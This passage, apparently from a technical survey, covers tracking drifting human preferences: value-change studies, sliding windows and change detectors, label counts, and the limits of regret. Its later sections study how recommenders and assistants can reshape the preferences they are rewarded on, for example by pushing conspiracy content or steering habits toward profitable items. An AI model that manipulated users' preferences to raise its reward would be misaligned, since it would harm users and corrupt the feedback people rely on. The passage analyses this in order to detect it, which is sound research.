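The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test of whether values themselves can change quickly. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) used data on Australians from the three years before the pandemic, from April 2020 (2,321 people) and from late 2020 (1,442 people). Values had been stable before the pandemic. By April, conservation values had become more important and openness to change less important. By the end of the year, openness had returned to its earlier level and conservation had fallen slightly.

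Some shifts were even shorter. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) summarizes a Polish study by Bojanowska and colleagues, which found that concern for security and caring for others rose in the first two weeks of lockdown, but the increase tended to disappear within another two weeks. Other changes lasted, such as a greater emphasis on following rules.

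Vecchione surveyed 187 Italians in July 2020, when there were few infections, and again during the severe wave that November. Average values did not change, but individuals' values shifted by different amounts. People whose income had fallen were more likely to attach greater importance to conservation values. Vecchione also cites evidence that values can change after the diagnosis of a serious illness, migration or war. The timing of an individual's change may therefore depend on private events that do not affect public opinion.

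### How many labels slow drift requires

To convert these speeds into labels, suppose that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B rises from 30% to 70% over 25 years. That is 1.6 points a year, about as fast as support for same-sex marriage grew. Annotators supply 10,000 labels a year on pairs that raise the issue. The mean then moves by 0.0000016 per label, and a single yes-or-no label has noise of about 0.5. The earlier window formula gives

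w = (2 × 0.5² / 0.0000016²)^(1/3) ≈ 5,800 labels

With only 500 relevant labels a year, the best window holds fewer labels but covers more time:

| | 10,000 labels a year | 500 labels a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best window | 5,800 labels | 790 labels |
| Time it covers | 7 months | 19 months |
| Lag behind current opinion | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Random error | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Typical total error | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |

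Cutting the labels to a twentieth less than triples the error, so slow drift can be tracked with few labels. The smaller supply is also more realistic. At Netflix's rate of 300 ratings a week, 500 a year on one issue would be one rating in 31. If news events affect all labels from the same week, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu found on Arena, the random error will be larger and the best window longer.

The exact length of the window hardly matters. With 10,000 labels a year, a two-year window would double the error to 1.6 points, but this would change the ranking of the two answers only while opinion is nearly evenly divided. The seven-month window would start to rank A first about three and a half months after a majority came to prefer it. A model that pooled all labels would not do so until the end of the 25 years, twelve and a half years after the majority changed.

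Most attitudes probably drift more slowly. If an attitude drifts 3.5 points a decade and 10,000 labels are collected a year, the best window is 16,000 labels, or 19 months, with a typical error of 0.5 points.

A change detector on its own reacts very slowly to such drift. With 10,000 labels a year, the GLR test would take about four years to raise an alarm, and opinion would have moved 6.5 points by then. With 500 labels a year, it would take more than ten years, and opinion would have moved 17 points.

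### A 20-point shift in a day

Now suppose that the share of people who prefer A falls from 60% to 40% in a day and stays there. The detector in this table has at least 1,000 earlier labels and uses the same threshold as before:

| | 10,000 labels a year | 500 labels a year |
|---|---|---|
| GLR test raises an alarm | 9 days | 6 months |
| Best window for slow drift ranks B first | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
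| That window contains no outdated labels | 7 months | 19 months |

The detector shortens the period of wrong rankings by more than three months when labels are plentiful, and by about as much when they are scarce. In the second case, it still takes half a year to detect the shift. When the alarm comes, the developer can keep the roughly 250 labels collected since the shift and use them to estimate current opinion to within about three points, which is enough to rank B first.

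A shorter window could react about as fast. With 500 labels in the window, about 250 new ones are enough to reverse the ranking, which takes nine days at the higher rate. But its random error is always 2.2 points, compared with a total error of 0.8 points for the longer window. This may be acceptable if the developer only needs to rank answers that differ clearly in popularity. It would be a worse choice for a model that has to get many close comparisons right.

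A developer will hear about an invasion or a lockdown without a statistical test, and can then check whether preferences have shifted. If the old share is known precisely, a single planned test needs about 50 new labels to have an 80% chance of confirming a 20-point shift. The GLR test needs about 250 because it has to keep false alarms rare over years of continuous testing. It seems sensible to reserve some labels for these planned tests and use the detector for changes with no obvious cause.

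### A single user

Slow change in a population may be made up of sudden changes in individuals. Keskintürk and colleagues write the average change as the product of three quantities: the share of people who changed, how far they moved and how one-sided the movement was. A rise of 1.6 percentage points a year in support for A could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to prefer A, or that 1.6% of people switched to it completely each year. A model of the whole public can treat these cases alike, but a model of one user has to distinguish gradual drift from an abrupt switch.

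Suppose a student gives three ratings a day that all bear on whether she likes concise answers. She used to like them 75% of the time and now likes them 25%. With 200 earlier ratings, the GLR test takes about 32 new ones, or 11 days, to detect the change. A window of her last 50 ratings would fall below 50% after about eight days. The window's random error of about six points does little harm because her preference is strong both before and after the change. For large changes in one person, a short window can do as well as a detector and is simpler.

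Neither method handles a moderate change well. If the student's liking for concise answers falls by 20 points and the detector has only 200 earlier ratings, the average evidence never reaches the threshold, however many new ratings she gives. With 1,000 earlier ratings, detection takes about 250 new ones, or 12 weeks. She could instead tell the assistant in one sentence that she wants more detail, and PAHF could store that as a note.

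Slow change in one person's values is even less practical to infer from ratings. Suppose that her view on some moral issue drifts by 1.6 points a year and that one in 50 of her ratings, or about 22 a year, bears on it. The best window is then 98 ratings, or four and a half years' worth, and the typical error is six points. It would be better to ask her about such issues from time to time, or to rely on what people with similar views prefer.

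### Drift with occasional jumps

Finnish support for NATO membership was steady for years, jumped and then kept rising. A window suited to slow drift works for the quiet years but not for the jump, while a change detector can catch the jump but miss slow drift. A developer can combine them by estimating current opinion from a long window and running a GLR test on the labels inside it. After an alarm, the developer drops the labels from before the estimated change and lets the window refill.

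Slow drift will not set off this detector. By the earlier formula for a steady decline, drift within the best window adds only 1/16 to the GLR statistic, whatever its speed, far below the threshold of about 18.

A 20-point jump triggers an alarm after about 240 labels, or nine days at 10,000 labels a year. Within a window of 5,800 labels, the test can typically detect jumps of about eight points or more. Smaller jumps usually go undetected, so the old labels bias the estimate until they leave the window, but the error is smaller.

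The combination works less well with 500 labels a year, because a window of 790 labels is barely long enough to detect a jump of 20 points. The test would reach its threshold only when about half the labels in the window were new, and by then the window's average would already have crossed 50%. The developer can fix this by running the detector on a longer history of labels than the estimate uses. With five years of labels, the detector would again need about 240 new ones, or six months. Steady drift of eight points over those five years would add only about 2 to the test statistic.

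ADWIN also combines a window with a detector, but its window would become too long under slow drift. DAL's results under slow random drift suggest that a detector without a window may be enough if the system only has to choose the best of a few options.

False alarms are the main practical risk, because a week of unusual news could shift many labels at once. The pandemic studies suggest that some real shifts fade within weeks or months. The developer should therefore archive the old labels after an alarm instead of deleting them.

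### Matching methods to kinds of change

The label counts below use the same examples as before.

| Kind of change | Method | Labels needed to adapt | Knowledge required | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift in public opinion | Sliding window or discounting | 5,800 in memory at 10,000 a year | Speed of drift and noise | Near-optimal for scheduled restarts if V is known | Months of outdated rankings after a jump |
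| Rare, large jumps | GLR test with restarts (GLR-klUCB, DAL) | About 250 for a 20-point shift | Neither S nor the size of changes | Near-optimal if changes are large and well separated | Misses small or brief changes |
| Slow drift with jumps | Long window with a detector | About 240 for a 20-point jump | Speed of drift and noise | Neither part's proof covers the pair | Alarms caused by passing events |
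| Unknown mixture | MASTER | Tests can't fire within 143 billion rounds for two options | Horizon, but not S or V | Optimal rate, with a disputed proof | Never reacts |
| Drift in stored comparisons | NS-DPO | Depends on γ | Dates of labels and total movement | Error shrinks with more data if total movement stays fixed | Discounts old labels that are still valid |
| Change in part of a user's taste | PEARL | Explores more after one failed prediction, but retrains only every 1,000 interactions | Exploration and retraining settings | Too loose to be informative in its own test | Also explores attributes that have not changed |
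| Change that a user can put into words | PAHF | One correction | Which stored note the correction concerns | About one mistake per change | User doesn't notice or report the mistake |
| Return of an earlier taste | Saved reward models | About six | A saved model for each taste | None for irregular returns | Mistakes a new taste for an old one |

The number of relevant labels often matters more than the choice of algorithm. To detect a 20-point shift within a month, the GLR test needs 250 labels a month on the affected pairs, or 3,000 a year. A developer with 500 a year would gain more from collecting extra labels on a few important issues than from using a better detector. For a single user, an easy way to correct the assistant would probably help most.

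### What cumulative regret leaves out

The regret guarantees bound a sum of losses that doesn't depend on when each loss occurs or who bears it, so two very different systems can look equally good.

Suppose a user's partner has just died, and the assistant answers her next 20 messages with the jokes she used to enjoy. If each answer loses 0.5, the total regret is 10. An assistant that loses a barely perceptible 0.001 per answer also reaches 10 after 10,000 answers. Most people would consider the first assistant's failure much worse, because it happened all at once and when she was most vulnerable. Developers could reveal such failures by reporting the loss over the first 20 or 100 answers after each change, alongside the total.

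Some mistakes also do much more harm than others. If a user develops a nut allergy, a single recipe with nuts could kill her. In a standard bandit problem, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that recipe loses at most 1, the same as two overlong answers that lose 0.5 each. A method that needs 30 bad outcomes to detect a change is unsuitable here, however low its regret. The assistant should act on the first mention of the allergy and ask if it is unsure.

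Averages can also hide a change within a group. Between 2022 and 2026, overall support for same-sex marriage fell by six points in Gallup's polls. Republican support fell from 55% to 37%, while Democratic support stayed at 87%. The gap between the parties grew from 32 to 50 points, which a model of average opinion would not show.

The problem is worse for small groups. Suppose a group supplies 5% of the 10,000 yearly labels and its preference for an answer falls by 40 points. The overall average falls by only two points. The GLR test would need about 24,000 new labels to detect that drop, or more than two years' worth, even with unlimited old labels. A separate test on the group's own labels, with two years of history, would need about 52 new ones, which take less than six weeks to collect. A developer who looks only at total regret has little incentive to run this test, since 95% of users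 are unaffected.

Dynamic regret also treats every change as one to follow, even if people would later regard it as a passing mood. Suk and Kpotufe's significant shifts exclude some brief changes, but only because ignoring them loses little reward, regardless of whether people would want the system to follow them.

A developer could adapt Kiley and Vaisey's method to identify lasting changes. The same people would judge the same pairs on three occasions, and the developer would check whether those who switched at the second kept their new choice at the third. This would take many labels. In the abortion example, 2,259 people gave 6,777 answers, yet the excess of 18 was only 2.3 times its standard error. The developer would also have to wait until the third round to decide.

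The system could keep two estimates, a slow one for settled preferences and a fast one for the current mood. During a lockdown, people may well want more cautious answers, and the system can use the fast estimate to provide them. Because the slow estimate would barely change, the system could return to its earlier behaviour when the mood passed. The developer would still have to decide which requests each estimate should govern, and could not use regret to make that decision.

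## When the system influences the preferences it tracks

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner's actions don't affect how the reward function changes. This assumption is doubtful for a recommender or an assistant that someone uses every day, because people may come to like what the system keeps showing them.

### Perfect tracking of a taste the system created

Suppose a video service can show a user documentaries or short clips, and she rates both 0.6 at first. Each documentary she watches raises her rating of documentaries by 0.01 and lowers her rating of clips by 0.01. Each clip does the reverse. Her rating can't rise above 0.9 for documentaries or 0.7 for clips, and neither rating can fall below 0.3.

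The service happens to start with a clip. Clips now stand at 0.61 and documentaries at 0.59, so a learner that knows her taste exactly shows another clip, and then another. It picks the best option of every round and has no dynamic regret. The same would be true if it had started with a documentary:

| Shown in all 1,000 rounds | Final rating of documentaries | Final rating of clips | Total reward | Dynamic regret |
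|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 0.3 | 0.7 | 699 | 0 |
| Documentaries | 0.9 | 0.3 | 895 | 0 |

Dynamic regret does not capture the difference of 196 because it takes the user's taste in each round as given. In the first row, the user has already watched hundreds of clips by the time they compare documentaries with clips.

Forced exploration can cause the drift it is meant to detect. If a viewer's preferences start at 0.62 for documentaries and 0.60 for clips, showing her two exploratory clips makes her prefer clips. The two clips add only 0.02 to dynamic regret, and a learner that tracks her preferences perfectly will show clips from then on.

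### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that does register the difference. Let f(t; x₁, …, x_t) be the reward in round t if the learner has chosen x₁ to x_t. Policy regret compares the learner with the best option played from the start:

policy regret = max over x of [sum over t of f(t; x, …, x)] − sum over t of f(t; x₁, …, x_t)

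The clip-only service has a policy regret of 196. Ordinary regret replaces the first term with f(t; x₁, …, x_{t−1}, x), so the user reacts to what the learner showed in earlier rounds, but the reference player is scored for showing x in the current one. Arora and colleagues point out that this situation could never occur, and that a learner can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

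No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, because the learner's first choice can permanently lower its rewards. With two options, the learner starts with one of them at least half the time. Suppose that a user who sees that option first rates everything 0 from then on, and otherwise rates everything 1. The learner then loses about T/2 on average compared with always showing the other option. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because both options always earn the same after the first round.

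The outlook is better if rewards depend only on the current choice and the last m choices. Arora and colleagues let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose once per batch of b rounds, repeat that choice throughout the batch, and report back only the average reward. If the algorithm's ordinary regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, policy regret is of order

√(bT) + mT/b

The second term covers the start of each batch, when the user is still reacting to the previous batch. Batches of about T^(1/3) rounds give a rate of T^(2/3).

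In the video example, 60 documentaries in a row erase the effect of all earlier clips. Suppose the user is used to clips, and rates documentaries 0.3 and clips 0.7. Over a batch of 20 rounds, documentaries average only 0.40, so clips look better. Over 200 rounds, documentaries average 0.81 and look better than clips. But she would have enjoyed a clip more than any of the first 20 documentaries. The service earns more reward in the long run by changing her preferences, which counts as a success under policy regret.

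### When influence follows a known form

In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) studied a recommender that offers a menu of k items in each round. The user picks one with probability proportional to its score, and the scores depend on the mix of items she has chosen so far.

Even a recommender that knows exactly how a user's scores depend on her history can't guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed way of drawing menus, because some of these strategies pay off late and only after an early commitment that can't be undone. Agarwal and Brown use a weaker benchmark, the mixes of items that a recommender can bring about in any round, whatever the user chose before. Against these mixes, their algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), provided that every item keeps some minimum score and that the recommender can learn the whole scoring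 rule by observing the user near a single mix.

The benchmark can be easy to meet. For example, if the user picks at random from menus of two, no item can make up more than half of her choices. But under a further condition on the minimum score, the benchmark approximately covers every sufficiently varied mix of items, which gives recommenders a reason to keep their recommendations diverse. Narrow recommendations can lead the user into a "rabbit hole" that is hard to get her out of.

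In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), the same authors let the user forget. A known discount factor shrinks the influence of her past choices, much as D-UCB shrinks the weight of old ratings. If her scores also rise roughly in proportion to familiarity, a recommender can compete with nearly every mix of items. For a memory of T^c rounds, its regret is of order

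T^(1 − c/2) + T^(1/2 + c/2)

The best case is c = ½. Her preferences change too quickly to learn accurately if her memory is shorter, and the recommender can't move them fast enough if it is longer. For a million rounds and a memory of 1,000, the formula gives about 63,000. The full bound also contains the fourth power of the number of items, which is a factor of 10,000 for ten items and makes the bound vacuous at this horizon.

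In both papers, the reward goes to the recommender and could be advertising revenue. The second algorithm earns a high reward by gradually shifting the user's habits until she nearly always picks the most profitable item. These results show that a system can learn to earn a high reward from a user it influences, but they don't show that the user benefits.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

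A developer who wants the system to serve the user has to decide which of the user's changing preferences it should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this choice with a model in which the reward function depends on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses by this in the first round, breaks even in the second and is 800 ahead after ten. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

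| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so rewards influence even more |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in her old preferences, or makes her miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
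| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One version that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must find the system at least as good as none | Often permits only inaction |

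The flaw in the initial objective is the least obvious. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet, and keeps pushing him to be one even after he has come to hate that life.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that people would welcome. If the system nudged Bob to exercise instead of promoting conspiracy theories, he might resent the nudges while he is unfit and enjoy them once he is fit. The ratings could be identical, so no method that uses only ratings can distinguish the two cases.

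### What windows, discounts and restarts assume

Tracking methods also choose among these objectives, though developers rarely present them that way. A bandit algorithm that plays the option with the highest current estimate is roughly myopic, since it doesn't plan to change anyone. The forgetting rule determines whose judgement goes into the estimate:

- **Sliding window:** every version of the user from the last w rounds has an equal say.
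- **Discounting:** all her past versions have a say, but with a memory of 1,000 rounds, the user of 1,000 rounds ago counts 37% as much as today's.
- **Scheduled restart:** every version since the last restart has an equal say, so the estimate represents only the present user just after a restart and a whole block of her past just before the next.

Carroll and colleagues would call each of these mixtures a privileged reward function. The developer chose it for statistical accuracy, not because a person's past and present preferences ought to be combined in that way.

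The objective is different if the developer trains an assistant to plan whole conversations against a reward model. The reward model is fixed between updates, so the assistant optimizes for the preferences the user had at the last update. More frequent updates shorten the lag but don't prevent lock-in. If the assistant has kept Bob a believer, he will approve of that in his new labels, and a shorter window will only register his approval sooner.

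Methods that learn from feedback over longer periods come closer to the real-time objective. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu's method picks the window length that earns the most reward over a whole block, so it can favour a window that happens to make the user easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show a similar effect in recommenders that greedily pick whatever they predict will maximize a long-term measure, such as time spent per session. If the developer keeps retraining the predictor on new data and its predictions are accurate enough, the system converges to the policy a long-term planner would choose. It can therefore learn to influence users without planning ahead.

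### How much AI systems shift preferences

The studies from 2026 find real but mostly modest shifts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Three quarters of them first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary. Relative to the summary, the conversations shifted people's reported values towards personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three assistants moved them in nearly the same direction. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, which may explain part of the effect.

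The shift had largely disappeared by the next task, but a developer who collects ratings at the end of conversations would still get every label from someone whose values the conversation had just shifted. Using a longer window or collecting more labels would not remove this bias.

Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

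Repeated use can also change people's judgments of a system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Participants found it more useful each day, whether or not it adapted to them. A developer could easily mistake this increase for evidence that the system was learning participants' preferences. By the end, people also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI.

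Participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice if the AI had no personal information about them or if it remembered earlier conversations, but not if it used a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The difference between the questionnaire and no-information groups was clear for advice from experts and marginal for advice from friends. Every group talked to an AI, so the study can't show how much of the overall decline came from the AI and how much from five days of discussing relationship problems. It suggests that design choices affect what people want from one another, which ratings of the assistant would not reveal.

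*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the concern from single users to whole populations and cites older evidence from social media. A Facebook experiment on 689,003 people changed the emotions they expressed by altering what their feeds showed. In another study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarized and reported greater well-being.

### Whether to follow every change

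Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The case for obeying the second request is that it is her life and she has to live with the decision. Nearly all preferences have outside causes, and a developer who decides which of them are genuine gains a great deal of power over users. Holding people to their old wishes can also harm them. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question.

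But suppose the assistant had spent months soothing Alice's worries about her health because this earned better ratings than nagging her. If it now follows her new wish, its training rewards it for having changed her mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may be right to ignore. Someone's later decisions should count if they reflect better-formed preferences, but perhaps the earlier ones should count instead if the person has merely stopped considering all the available information. The paper concludes that developers need to understand the mechanism behind a change before they can choose a technical remedy.

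It seems best to follow people's present judgement by default, except where the system itself may have changed it, especially if the system benefits from the change. An experiment can identify these changes, which ratings from normal use can't. The video service could show documentaries to one random group of new users and clips to another, then ask everyone which they prefer. About 100 people per group would be enough to detect a 20-percentage-point difference with 80% power.

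Such a difference would prove that the system influenced users, but not that it harmed them, since a good tutor is supposed to change what students enjoy. The service could then tell users how their tastes had shifted and ask whether they want the shift to continue. It should probably ask some time after they last used the system, because the effect faded quickly in the study by Rahman and colleagues. Users whose tastes have changed permanently may still approve of the change for the same reason that Bob does. An experiment can also miss influence that takes years to develop or spreads from one group to the other through friends and family.
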